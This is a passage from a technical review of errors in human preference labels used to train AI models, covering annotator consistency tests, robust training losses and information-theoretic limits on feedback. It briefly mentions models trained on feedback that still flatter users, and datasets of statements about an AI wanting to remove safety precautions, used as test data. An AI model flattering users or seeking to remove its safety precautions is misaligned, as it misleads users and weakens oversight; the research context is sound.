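Four proposed tests measure how consistently an annotator labels items. The first repeats an item at a later time, and low agreement suggests non-attitudes. The second changes the wording but not the meaning, and a large change in the label suggests a constructed preference. The third reverses the order of the answers, which can expose people who take the first acceptable option. For these three, an annotator's consistency is the share of repeats that get the same label or, on a 100-point scale, scores within about 15 points of each other. The fourth checks whether an annotator's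 labels correlate across related items, such as several questions about privacy.

### Results from PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of similar items that the same person had scored at least 15 points apart. They found 136 such pairs out of 683 (19.9%) in PRISM and 240 out of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, though neither percentage measures error alone.

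In PRISM, 135 of the 136 pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical answers. In the other 71, the annotator may have been scoring a real difference between the answers. An appendix gives a much higher rate, 54.9%, for a wider pool of 43,933 pairs. That rate is almost the same for loosely similar prompts as for identical ones, which suggests that differences between the answers may cause much of it.

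The strongest evidence from PRISM is a set of 44 cases in which the prompt, answer and model were the same, yet the scores differed by 15 to 90 points. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of these as non-attitudes (57%), 14 as constructed preferences (32%), four as artifacts and one as genuine. They selected the cases for being inconsistent, so the 57% does not apply to labels in general, and they acknowledge that they cannot estimate the overall share of non-attitudes. The classification is also partly circular, because one of the coding questions was whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about the content. All 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, were classified as non-attitudes, though an annotator who had stopped reading could have given the same scores.

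In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. No one rated a prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared each annotator's ratings of similar prompts. All 673 comparisons come from seven pairs of prompts. In four of the pairs, the researchers expected one prompt to get a higher rating, for instance because it concerned younger children. By the definitions in their appendix, 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" comparisons are cases where the annotator correctly gave a clearly higher rating to the prompt that the researchers also considered more harmful.

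Each of the other three pairs contained one request worded in two ways. Ratings differed by no more than 15 points in 70.8% of these comparisons, and by more than 30 points in 16.7%. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

Two of these pairs show why it matters whether annotators share an error. The average rating of the reactor request fell from 79.6 to 64.7 when the wording changed. Adding annotators would not remove this shift, because it affects the whole panel. In the second pair, about how to reverse-engineer an app, 22% of annotators changed their rating by more than 30 points, but changes in opposite directions nearly cancelled out, leaving averages of 48.2 and 49.3.

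### Inconsistency and harm ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues also claim that inconsistent annotators are more lenient about harm. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each annotator and theme

inconsistency ratio = variance of the ratings within the theme / expected variance of as many ratings drawn at random from the same annotator

Annotators whose ratio was below the median rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful, on average, than those above it. The correlation between the ratio and the average harm rating was −0.65.

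This ratio is a poor measure of inconsistency for these prompts because Li and colleagues designed the set to range from benign to harmful, so ratings within a theme should vary. Suppose the prompts in one theme deserve ratings of 20, 50 and 80. An annotator who gives those ratings has a high variance within the theme, while one who rates all three 80 has a ratio of zero and an average 30 points higher. Annotators who rate a theme near the top of the scale also have little room to vary. Dividing by each person's variance only partly corrects for this, since the same person may use the middle of the scale for other themes. In the paper's statistical model, differences between themes account for over four times as much variance in the ratio as differences between annotators (0.036 against 0.008).

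The reported effects of filtering are probably overstated as well. Ghafouri and colleagues state that removing the less consistent annotators shifts average ratings by 13.2 points and flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. But 13.2 is the difference between the average ratings of the two halves of the annotators, so removing one half would move the overall average by only about 6.6. The verdicts come from simulated panels of five people, with a cut-off at 50. According to the appendix, 17 verdicts flip when the panel contains only consistent annotators, and 11 flip when it contains only inconsistent ones. The 18.6% appears to add the two, since 28 of 150 prompts is 18.7%. Filtering alone would then flip 17 verdicts, or 11%. Verdicts also flip more easily in this dataset than in most, because Li and colleagues aimed for 64% of the prompts to fall in the three middle levels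 of harm.

Nobody trained a reward model on the filtered labels, and Ghafouri and colleagues describe the effect on trained models as an open question. Age, education, politics and other traits explained almost none of the differences in the ratio, so a developer could not use these traits to screen for it in advance.

### Objections and replies

A defender of standard methods might propose handling all these errors with a richer noise model that has parameters for each annotator and item. Such a model could in principle separate the four types of error, but only with data from repeated and reworded questions, which most preference datasets lack. Ghafouri and colleagues argue, soundly, that the types need different treatment, because a non-attitude contains no information about values, whereas a constructed preference contains some if the wording stays the same. They also argue that the errors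 lean towards leniency, but the problems with the ratio weaken this argument.

Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistency persists among annotators who pass attention checks, and that it varies with wording and content. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that a few inattentive annotators cause the inconsistency, but it doesn't rule out lapses by people who passed the check and lost concentration later.

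They concede more to the remaining objections. Full testing is expensive, though even a small set of repeated labels would be informative. Random errors may average out in large datasets, but systematic errors do not. Human preferences may matter less as developers turn to automatic checks, although safety training and personalization still depend on them. We don't yet know how common these problems are in other datasets or how much they affect the resulting models.

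### The same choice three days later

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) includes a small test of how time affects comparisons. People compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT, only one of which used personal information about them. Ten participants returned three days later and compared the same answers again, without seeing their earlier choices.

| First choice | Preferred the same answer again | Rate |
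|---|---|---|
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

Stronger preferences were more stable, as a logistic model would predict for larger gaps. With so few people, the difference between the two rates could easily be due to chance. It is about 1.4 standard errors even if we treat the 75 comparisons as independent.

A rate of 58.6% can also reflect a weak but real preference. Someone who picks A with probability p on each occasion makes the same choice twice with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 58.6% when p is 0.71. The test also counted a switch to "about the same" as a failure, which lowered the rate. The researchers evaluated their reward models only on the "much better" labels, which made the test cleaner but left out the close comparisons. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that a preference that holds in 75% of contexts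 can be worth training on. They are concerned about labels that reflect no preference, or that change with features a model shouldn't learn, such as wording.

### Consistent answers to different questions

An annotator can pass all four tests and still measure the wrong thing. Suppose some annotators take "helpful" to mean informative, while others take it to mean emotionally supportive. Given a choice between an informative but cold answer and a warm but vague one, the first group will always pick the informative answer and the second the warm one, whatever the day, order or surface wording. The developer sees two stable groups and might train a personalized model for each, when the better remedy is to explain what "helpful" means.

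Psychologists call the missing property measurement invariance. *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) gives the standard definition, which for labels amounts to

P(label | target value, group) = P(label | target value)

For a given target value, the probability of each label should not depend on the annotator's group. Consistency tests miss violations of this condition because they compare two answers from the same person, who interprets the question the same way both times.

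Weaker forms of invariance are enough for some purposes. If two groups differ only in severity, they will still rank answers alike. In *DisaBench* (2026), four annotators rated prompts for harm to disabled people. Their median ratings ranged from 2 to 4, but they ranked the categories of harm almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99. Their ratings are therefore a better guide to which categories are worst than to which prompts exceed a fixed limit.

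A developer can look for violations by matching people from two groups who gave similar labels on most items and checking whether they differ on a particular one. This method, called differential item functioning analysis, works only if both groups read the other items the same way. If one group understands "helpful" differently across all the items, the developer will learn more by asking people to explain their choices.

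### A test plan for a new dataset

The cheapest plan that Ghafouri and colleagues suggest adds 5% to 10% to the cost of labeling. Each annotator relabels 5% to 8% of their items, with at least 20 other items between the first label and the repeat, and supplies at least 15 to 20 repeats in total. That is enough to spot someone who answers at random most of the time, but not to rank annotators. Over 20 repeats, someone who makes the same choice again 75% of the time will usually match their first label 11 to 19 times, and someone who guesses will match it at least 11 times about 41% of the time.

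The plan below instead pools the repeated labels from all annotators. It assumes 50 annotators who each compare 200 pairs at $0.50 per label, for a basic cost of $5,000.

| Source of error | What to add | Extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Five earlier pairs per annotator, in a later session | 250 |
| Order | Five others in the same session, with the answers swapped | 250 |
| Wording | Five others in the same session, with the question reworded | 250 |
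| Related items | Several pairs that test the same quality, among the ordinary ones | 0 |
| Lasting differences between annotators | Five annotators instead of one on 100 pairs | 400 |
| Errors everyone makes | Ten golden questions per annotator | 500 |
| Different readings of the question | Short interviews with ten annotators about their choices | 0 |

The 1,650 extra labels cost $825, and the expert answers and interviews take additional time. A developer with less money could start with the time test and the golden questions, which cost $375. The repeated pairs should be a random sample of all pairs, so that the rates apply to the whole dataset. With 250 repeats per test and agreement near 70%, differences of less than about eight percentage points between the first three tests could be due to chance.

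If people often give different answers to an identical pair, the developer can offer a tie button or buy more labels per pair. If their answers change only when the pair is swapped or reworded, randomizing the order or using several wordings will help more. When each person is consistent but people disagree with each other, the interviews can help show whether they hold different values or understood the question differently. If annotators agree on the wrong answer to a golden question, the developer should first recheck the expert's answer, then find out what the annotators missed and show it to them before they choose.

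## Training on labels known to contain errors

A developer who knows roughly what is wrong with a set of labels can allow for it during training. The developer can change the loss, the quantity that training minimizes, to cancel the effect of the expected label flips. The developer can also give doubtful labels less weight, drop them, or assume a lower β for them. How well each method works depends on the source of the errors, and a method that works well on accidental clicks can worsen a misjudgment that labelers share.

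### Cancelling the flips

Let g be the score of answer A minus the score of answer B, and let y be +1 for a label that favors A and −1 for one that favors B. The standard loss is ℓ(y) = −log σ(y × g), which is small when the scores agree with the label.

If a fraction ε of judgments get flipped in recording, we want a new loss L whose average over the flips equals the standard loss on the original judgment. A judgment y produces the label y with probability 1 − ε and the label −y with probability ε, so L has to satisfy

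(1 − ε) × L(y) + ε × L(−y) = ℓ(y)

(1 − ε) × L(−y) + ε × L(y) = ℓ(−y)

Multiplying the first line by 1 − ε and the second by ε, then subtracting, removes L(−y). Since (1 − ε)² − ε² = 1 − 2ε, what remains is

L(y) = [(1 − ε)ℓ(y) − εℓ(−y)] / (1 − 2ε)

The first equation also proves that this loss is unbiased. For example, when ε = 0.2, the gap is 1 and the judgment is for A, the standard loss is 0.313. L is −0.020 if the label is unchanged and 1.647 if it is flipped, so its expected value is 0.8 × (−0.020) + 0.2 × 1.647 = 0.313.

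The price is extra variance. The flips add a variance of

ε(1 − ε) × g² / (1 − 2ε)²

to the loss on each label. For a gap of 1 this is 0.06 at a flip rate of 5%, 0.44 at 20% and 6 at 40%. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, brought this loss into preference training, under the name robust DPO. They show that, for a simple class of models, a developer needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels as with clean data. That is 1.2 times as many at 5%, 2.8 at 20% and 25 at 40%.

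Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tested the corrected loss on 10,000 pairs of film reviews, where a sentiment classifier defined the more positive review as the better one, and flipped 40% of the labels at random. After 1,000 training steps, reviews written by a model trained with plain DPO scored 0.88 on average. With the corrected loss, the average was 0.99, the same as for plain DPO on clean labels. The researchers had removed pairs with nearly equal scores, so the flips were the only noise, and the correction used the true flip rate as its ε. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, where nobody knows the flip rate, they tried four values of ε and got the best results with 0.1. The best-performing ε may also make up for other flaws in the model, so the flip rate isn't necessarily 10%.

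Label smoothing, an older heuristic, uses the loss (1 − ε)ℓ(y) + εℓ(−y), which resembles the corrected loss but adds the second term instead of subtracting it. Smoothing keeps a model from becoming too confident but doesn't correct for flipped labels. If the true gap is 1 and 20% of labels are flipped, the standard loss gives an estimate of 0.57, and smoothing with ε = 0.2 gives 0.34.

### When the assumed flip rate is wrong

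With a gap of 1, evaluators judge A better 73.1% of the time, and a flip rate of 0.20 reduces A's share of the labels to 63.9%. A learner that assumes a flip rate of 0.05 calculates (0.639 − 0.05) / 0.90 = 0.654, which corresponds to a gap of 0.64.

| Assumed flip rate (true rate 0.20) | Recovered gap (true gap 1) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.57 |
| 0.05 | 0.64 |
| 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 0.30 | 1.71 |
| 0.37 or more | No finite value |

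Overestimating ε is the more harmful mistake. Once the assumed rate exceeds the share of labels for B, the best fit treats every label for B as an error, and training increases the gap without limit. A still ranks above B in every row, so a wrong ε does little harm if only the winner matters. It does more harm if the flip rate varies between topics, because the estimated gaps on the noisier topic will be too small relative to the others.

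Even the right ε does not fix the error in the comparison of the two summaries. Removing the 5% flips only moves the accurate summary's share from 0.458 back to 0.454, because the main error is in the judgment itself, which the correction leaves unchanged.

### How much noise ordinary training absorbs

Models can sometimes learn well from randomly flipped labels without a correction. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, analyze standard losses, including DPO's, after a limited number of training steps. In their setting, the model represents each example as a point on a high-dimensional sphere, and examples with opposite correct labels cluster around two different directions. If the clusters are tight and far apart and there are enough labels, the model gets almost all new examples right until the flip rate ε comes close to 50%. If the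 clusters overlap, the number of labels needed grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2ε)², and faster still as the clusters spread out.

Im and Li checked this on two sets of statements about an AI's wishes, flipping between 0% and 50% of the labels. One set was about removing safety precautions and the other about "acausal trades", which are deals between agents that cannot communicate. On Llama-3.1-8B, the centers of the two clusters were 5.1 units apart for the first set and 18.3 for the second, and more labels could be flipped in the second set before accuracy dropped. Separation also depends on the model, and for the first set it was 3.3 on a smaller Llama model and 7.2 on a version trained to follow instructions. Im and Li suggest measuring separation before deciding whether to use a robust loss.

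The analysis models recording errors as random flips, and random errors in judgment as choices that follow the logistic rule with a lower β. The tests used only artificial noise. If annotators instead overlook the same kind of flaw every time, the flawed answers will form their own cluster with the wrong label. The theory also allows only one correct label per example. Training keeps all the labels, but if 30% of people really prefer the other answer, their labels count as noise that good training overcomes.

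### Limiting the pull of surprising labels

Suppose the scores favor A by 5 and a label for B arrives. The label is probably a mistake, yet it pulls on the scores harder under the flip-corrected loss than under the standard loss. The table shows the size of this pull, measured by how steeply the loss changes with the gap between the two scores.

| Loss | Pull of a label that contradicts a gap of 5 |
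|---|---|
| Standard | 0.99 |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.2 | 0.79 |
| Flip-corrected, ε = 0.2 | 1.33 |
| Flip model inside the likelihood, ε = 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Hölder-DPO, default setting | 0.0003 |

The correction increases the influence of wrong labels on training, but it also increases the influence of the many correct ones, so the effects balance on average. They may not balance if there are few labels or if the model can memorize single examples.

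Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, put the flip model inside the likelihood instead. Apart from a constant, their loss is

−log[ε + (1 − 2ε) × σ(y × g)]

which is the flip formula for recorded labels, fitted by maximum likelihood. With unlimited labels on one pair and the right ε, it recovers the same gap as the flip-corrected loss, but a label that strongly contradicts the scores has almost no pull.

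They trained small models on real datasets, with and without added random label flips, and had GPT-5 compare the trained models with the model before preference training. This table gives the share of comparisons each method won with Llama-3.2-3B on Anthropic's data.

| Method | No added flips | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% |
| Robust DPO (flip-corrected) | 88.0% | 89.3% | 84.4% |
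| Flip model inside the likelihood | 90.8% | 90.4% | 85.6% |

The new loss did not always score highest. On a summarization dataset with 40% of the labels flipped, it scored 77.2%, while Dr. DPO scored 82.9%. Dr. DPO, a method from *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), gives more weight to the pairs the model already fits well.

Wang and colleagues also prove that overestimating ε is harmless, assuming everyone would prefer the same answer if there were no noise. Under that assumption the correct gap is infinite, so no estimate of it can be too large, which explains the apparent contradiction with the earlier table. When people really do split 73 to 27, the assumption fails, and a developer who sets ε high to be safe will treat the preferences of the 27% as slips.

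### Hölder-DPO and the labels it flags

Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, ask for more than a limited pull. They want a loss to be redescending, a term from robust statistics. It means that as a flipped label becomes more extreme, its influence on the trained model eventually falls to zero. They prove that DPO, robust DPO, label smoothing and Dr. DPO all lack this property, and propose Hölder-DPO, which has it. If p is the probability that the model gives to the recorded label, the loss with the default setting is

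−3p² + 2p³

The values of this loss at p and at 1 − p always add up to −1. A label for A and a label for B therefore push the model equally hard in opposite directions, so on a pair with many labels, the majority determines which way the model moves. Training keeps widening the gap whether A has 95% of the labels or 55%. This is why the method tolerates so many random flips, but it also means that the result no longer shows the size of a preference. With the two summaries, it would push the model towards certainty that the flawed one is better.

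After training, the developer can sort the labels by p, estimate what share are wrong, and drop that many from the bottom of the list. The estimate requires no clean data:

share of correct labels = (average p) × Σp² / Σp³

In tests on the film-review task with 40% of labels flipped at random, the default setting estimated that 24% of labels were wrong, and 93% of the labels it flagged had been flipped. A stronger setting estimated 41%, but only 83% of the labels it flagged had been flipped. In a separate test on multilingual chat data with 40% flips, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with Hölder-DPO won 63% of comparisons judged by GPT-4, compared with 58% for DPO.

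Fujisawa and colleagues then ran the method on Anthropic's data as released and estimated that about 25% of the labels were wrong. Dropping those labels improved the results of every training method they tried, again with GPT-4 as the judge. But the 25% is not a flip rate, because it also counts ordinary noisy choices. The method assumes that a correct model would give flipped labels a probability close to zero, which isn't true of close pairs. If nobody ever misclicked, every pair had a gap of 1, and the model had learned this gap exactly, the formula would still give an error rate of 14%.

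The two flagged examples in the paper's appendix don't look like slips either. In one, a user asks how to take cocaine at a party, and in the other, where to hide a camera among someone's belongings. In each case, both answers go along with the request to some extent, and the annotator chose the less informative one. Fujisawa and colleagues call this a flip because the rejected answer was more helpful, but an annotator trying to avoid harm would have deliberately made the same choice. Some annotators of this dataset judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, so at least some of the "mislabels" may be correct judgments of harmlessness. The method treats them as recording errors, and it will discard any minority view that is consistent enough for the model to assign it a low probability.

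Developers can also drop labels by scoring every pair with an existing reward model and removing pairs whose two responses get similar scores. *PORT* (2026) points out that this introduces the reward model's errors and can discard a whole pair when only part of the text is at fault. *PLC-DPO* (2026) adds a category for pairs with no preference in either direction, which would suit the non-attitudes that repeated labels reveal.

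Most of the evidence for robust losses comes from labels that researchers flipped at random. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) is a partial exception because it also flips labels according to answer length, creating a bias towards shorter answers. Its method beats earlier robust losses on both kinds of error. Real annotators have several such biases at once, and nobody marks which labels those biases affected.

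### Weighting by annotator reliability

Tests on real disagreement are rarer. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, use MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and add no noise. They first run Dawid and Skene's method, with ties as a third possible label, to estimate each annotator's confusion matrix and each pair's most probable true label. They drop the pairs whose most probable label is a tie, and weight the rest by how far reliable annotators agree:

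s = 1 − H, weight = ½ × (tanh(s / λ) + 1)

H is the entropy of the vote in bits, with each annotator's vote counted in proportion to their reliability. It is 0 for a unanimous vote and 1 for an even split. With λ = 1 and equally reliable annotators, a 5–0 vote gets a weight of 0.88 and a 3–2 vote gets 0.51. The weighting is mild because no pair's weight can fall below 0.5.

Dropping pairs is the harsher step. The share of ties rose from 12% under simple averaging to 29% under the new method for MultiPref, and from 12% to 32% for HelpSteer2. An experiment that removed one part at a time suggests that the inferred labels also matter more than the weights. The scores below are length-adjusted win rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges the answers.

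| Training on MultiPref | Win rate |
|---|---|
| DPO | 35.6% |
| With agreement weights only | 35.8% |
| With inferred labels only | 37.5% |
| With both | 38.3% |

With other models, training methods and benchmarks, the gains ranged from almost nothing to 20 points, and a few scores fell slightly. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues used each label's position in the list in place of an annotator's identity, which makes "reliability" hard to interpret for that dataset.

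The method allows for errors in judgment or recording, but it attributes both to the annotator and assumes that each pair has one true preference. A person with unusual but consistent tastes therefore looks unreliable, and their votes can even count against the responses they chose. If someone disagrees with the inferred labels on 80% of pairs and never votes for a tie, the confusion matrix treats their vote for B as evidence for A and multiplies the odds of A by four. Zhang and colleagues traced disagreement on many MultiPref pairs to differences over length, so some of the dropped pairs probably record real differences in taste.

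### Lowering β for biased judgments

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, aim at the judgment itself. A language model reads each comparison and estimates the probability D that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias, such as the sunk cost fallacy. The label then gets its own inverse temperature:

β = σ(k × (θ − D))

Here θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls.

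This method works because β depends on which answer the annotator chose. Lowering β for every label on a pair would backfire, as it did with the two summaries. Suppose three labels favor a biased answer and one favors a sound answer. With β = 1 for all four labels, the sound answer scores 1.10 lower than the biased one. Lowering β to 0.1 for the three biased labels makes the sound answer score 1.64 higher, and any β below a third for those labels is enough to put it ahead.

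Here β only weights the label and is no longer part of a feedback model, because the formula's probabilities for the two labels can add up to more than 100%. With a gap of 1, the formula would give the sound label a probability of 73% and the biased label 48%.

The tests used questions designed to trigger biases, each with one sound and one biased answer. Simulated annotators chose the biased answer three times out of four. On a dataset of about 29,000 cases, the trained model gave the sound answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 1.8% when β was fixed and 42.4% before any training. Most of this gain comes from the judge. The method beat fixed β by more than 80 percentage points on the 21 kinds of bias that the judge detected with over 85% accuracy, but by at most one point on the four that it detected less than 55% of the time. Horter and colleagues also needed some known answers to calibrate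 the judge and choose k and θ.

In the two-summaries example, the accurate summary would come out ahead if labels for B were given a β less than 0.85 times that of labels for A. But the judge would have to notice the error that most evaluators missed. The same mechanism would also discard a minority view that merely resembles a bias. For example, someone who prefers advice to finish a long project may be falling for the sunk cost fallacy or may value keeping commitments. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism and reply that they intervene only where long-running psychological research has shown that people choose less rationally.

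### Matching the remedy to the error

A pilot study with repeated labels and golden questions usually narrows down the source of the errors, and therefore which methods are suitable.

| What the pilot shows | Where the error arises | What to do in training | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered mistakes on easy golden questions | Recording | Use a flip-corrected loss or put the flip model inside the likelihood, with the measured ε | Setting ε too high |
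| A few annotators make most of those mistakes | Recording | Give each annotator a flip rate or a weight | Measuring reliability by agreement, which penalizes dissenters |
| People change their minds about close pairs | Judgment, at random | Keep the standard loss and buy more labels, or record ties | Dropping the close pairs, which show where the balance lies |
| Nearly everyone misses the same flaw | Judgment, shared | Model what evaluators believed, or reduce the weight of labels that a reliable checker flags | Any method that trusts the majority |
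| People disagree with each other but not with themselves | Often none, if they understood the question alike | Train separate models or predict a distribution | Any method that assumes one true preference |

Developers should compare any of these methods with standard training by testing both on a small set of expert-checked labels, because held-out labels from the original annotators contain the same shared mistakes. Before dropping any flagged labels, they should read a sample and count how many came from each annotator. If most came from a few people who answered the golden questions correctly, the labels probably reflect a different point of view rather than errors.

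## Calculating how much information the labels carry

A model trained on a set of labels can learn from them only the information they contain about the target value, whatever the training method. Information theory measures this information in bits. Some researchers have used information theory to argue that human feedback has a limit that more data cannot overcome.

### Bits in a single label

Entropy measures how uncertain we are about something:

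entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

where the sum runs over the possible values and p is the probability of each. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads 75% of the time has 0.81 bits. The mutual information between two quantities, written I(U; Y), is the average drop in our uncertainty about one when we learn the other.

Suppose exactly one of two answers meets a standard, each is equally likely to be the one that does, and the label is correct 75% of the time. Our uncertainty is 1 bit before we see the label and 0.81 bits afterwards, so the label carries 0.19 bits of information.

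A label that is *wrong* 75% of the time also carries 0.19 bits, because someone who knew this could choose the other answer. In the two-summaries example, 45.8% of labels favor the accurate summary. If a learner knows that one summary contains an error but not which one, each label carries 0.005 bits. A learner needs the right feedback model to use that information, and standard reward modeling would rate the summary with the error higher. Mutual information therefore limits what any learner can achieve, and a real learner may do much worse.

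A high entropy in the labels themselves doesn't mean that they are informative. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, points out that annotators can split evenly even when there is a large difference between two answers, if it is hard to notice. In Xing's model, which builds on rational inattention, β depends on how much attention the evaluator gives each pair. If the evaluator has no default leaning towards either answer and β is small, one label carries about

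β² × (variance of the preference gap) / 8

nats of information about the gap, where a nat is 1.44 bits. Halving β therefore quarters the information. With a gap that is equally likely to be +1 or −1 and β = 0.1, a label has an entropy of 1 bit but carries only 0.0018 bits about which answer is better.

### Two noisy stages

Suppose an evaluator misjudges 10% of pairs, and the recording flips 10% of judgments. Each stage alone would pass on 0.53 bits. The label is right when both stages work or both fail, which happens 82% of the time, so it carries 0.32 bits.

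The data-processing inequality gives the general rule. If the target value U affects the label Y only through the judgment H, then

I(U; Y) ≤ the smaller of I(U; H) and I(H; Y)

The weaker stage sets only an upper limit of 0.53 bits here, well above the actual 0.32, so improving the stronger stage can also help. The same inequality applies to anything a developer computes from the labels. A majority vote or a reward model can't contain more information about the target than the labels and any other data used to produce it.

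### Cao's lower bound on error

Cao uses this inequality to derive a limit on learning from feedback. The cognitive capacity of an evaluator is the most information their judgment could carry about the target value in a given context, over all the ways they could feasibly judge. The articulation capacity is the most information the label could carry about the judgment. Cao takes the smaller of the two in each context and averages over contexts to get a total capacity C. (Unlike the usual channel capacity, these figures assume a particular distribution of targets.)

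The next step is a list of M possible targets, all equally likely. Each has an action that suits it, with a loss of at most a. The same action has a loss of at least a + d under any other target on the list. Fano's inequality, a standard result about guessing from limited information, then gives

average loss ≥ (a + d) × (1 − (C + 1) / log₂ M)

with C in bits. If the right-hand side is negative, the bound says nothing.

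Suppose there are 1,024 possible targets and a label carries at most one bit. With a = 0 and d = 1, the loss is the probability of choosing the wrong target. Since log₂ 1,024 = 10, this probability is at least 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. The true figure is higher because a yes-or-no label can lead to at most two different guesses, so the learner is wrong at least 99.8% of the time.

Rearranging the formula gives the capacity needed for a given error rate. Reducing the error to 10% takes at least 8 bits. The required capacity grows with the logarithm of the number of targets, and Cao infers that serving many different values at once requires better feedback channels. The formula doesn't include the number of labels, so Cao concludes that "adding labels alone cannot cross the bound". On this view, the limit may help explain why models trained on ever more feedback still flatter users.

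### What happens with more labels

The formula doesn't include the number of labels because Cao defines the learner's action as a function of a single label and its context. The training set in Cao's theory contains many labels, but a new target is drawn for each one. In practice, developers usually collect thousands of labels about one fixed standard.

If n labels about the same target have independent errors, together they carry up to n times as much information as one, and the bound on the error becomes

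error ≥ 1 − (nC + 1) / log₂ M

For 1,024 targets and one bit per label, this lower bound on the error rate reaches zero at nine labels. Nine perfect yes-or-no answers can leave two candidates, so the actual error rate is 50%, but ten identify the target exactly. If each label carries 0.19 bits, an error rate of 10% requires at least 43 labels.

Newer bounds include the number of labels. Xing proves one that allows the developer to choose each comparison in light of earlier labels:

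error ≥ 1 − (Σ d + log 2) / log M

where the sum runs over the labels, and d is the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions that any two candidate targets make for a label. The bound falls as labels accumulate, but slowly if evaluators pay little attention. Suppose the preference gap is either +1 or −1 and a developer wants to get the sign right 95% of the time. By Xing's formula, this takes at least 4 labels when β = 1 and at least 325 when β = 0.1. *Boundary Mass in Feature Space as a Label-Budget Diagnostic for Representations* (2026) has a similar bound for randomly flipped labels, in which the limit on the information also grows in proportion to the number of labels.

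Feedback that only marks answers right or wrong can show how confident a model should be if there are enough marks. If a model gives 1,000 similar answers and 700 are right, its confidence in such answers should be about 70%, give or take three percentage points. *Disproving the Feasibility of Learned Confidence Calibration Under Binary Supervision* (2025) argues that a model can't learn how confident to be from this feedback because each mark carries at most one bit. This argument has the same problem as Cao's.

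Cao's conclusion does hold if all the labels record one fixed judgment. The table shows how many bits the labels carry together, again using the two stages with 10% error.

| Number of labels | New judgment for each label | Same judgment every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| 9 | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0.53 |

In the last column, extra labels remove the recording errors but leave the 10% chance that the judgment was wrong. Values for real annotators usually fall between the two columns, because annotators judge separately but share some of their errors.

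### Cao's upper bound

Cao also derives an upper bound on the loss, using PAC-Bayes theory, a way of guaranteeing that a model will do about as well on new data as on its training data. The standard guarantee, which holds with probability 1 − δ, is

loss on new data ≤ loss on training data + √((KL + log(1/δ)) / 2m)

Here m is the number of labels, and KL measures how far training moved the model from a starting point chosen in advance. The guarantee gets tighter with more labels as long as KL grows more slowly than m.

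Cao replaces KL with a limit on its average value. The limit contains the term m × C, because each label can give the model at most C nats of information about the targets. Dividing by 2m and taking the square root gives √(C/2), which doesn't shrink as the developer collects more labels. For a capacity of one bit it is 0.59, on a scale where the worst possible loss is 1. A version that holds with high probability is looser. If we allow a 5% chance that the limit on KL fails, the term becomes 2.6, which is above the worst possible loss, so the bound is uninformative. The bound also rises with C, so better evaluators make the guarantee weaker.

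The loss in the guarantee also has to be computable from the labels, but the loss we care about depends on the unseen target. Cao therefore uses the expected true loss given the label and its context. To calculate this, a developer must know how probable each target value is after seeing each label, which requires the feedback model. In the two-summaries example, the developer would already have to know that a label for the flawed summary is weak evidence for the accurate one.

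### Rodriguez Dominguez's error floor

Rodriguez Dominguez (2026), in *Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck*, argues for a limit that remains even with unlimited data. He divides the error in human feedback into three parts:

label = target + noise + preference distortion + (compressed target − target)

Noise is random error, and preference distortion is systematic error, such as a rater's bias toward confident answers. Semantic compression occurs when different target values receive the same label, as when a rater using a five-point scale gives a 4 to both a good answer and a slightly better one.

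His main theorem is that if a learner gets information about the target only from people, its true loss stays at least some positive amount γ above the best possible loss, however many labels it gets. In the proof, he first assumes that training finds a model that fits the human labels as well as any model can. He then defines γ as the smallest amount by which such a model falls short of the true target, and assumes that γ is positive. The conclusion only restates this assumption. He never derives γ from the three kinds of error or uses the condition that all the information comes from people.

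Noise alone doesn't produce a floor. If ratings scatter evenly around the true value, the model with the lowest squared error on the ratings predicts the true value, so γ = 0.

Rodriguez Dominguez restates the result in several mathematical frameworks, including rate–distortion theory, which asks how little information is enough to reproduce something with a given average error. For a balanced yes-or-no target and an error rate D, the answer is

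R(D) = 1 − (entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability D)

so a guess based on 0.19 bits must be wrong at least 25% of the time. He applies this to a trained model by arguing that it can't contain more information about the target than a label does. This leaves out that the model learned from many labels and that it also sees the prompt and the answer. A model that has learned to recognize factual errors can assess a new summary correctly when nobody has labeled it.

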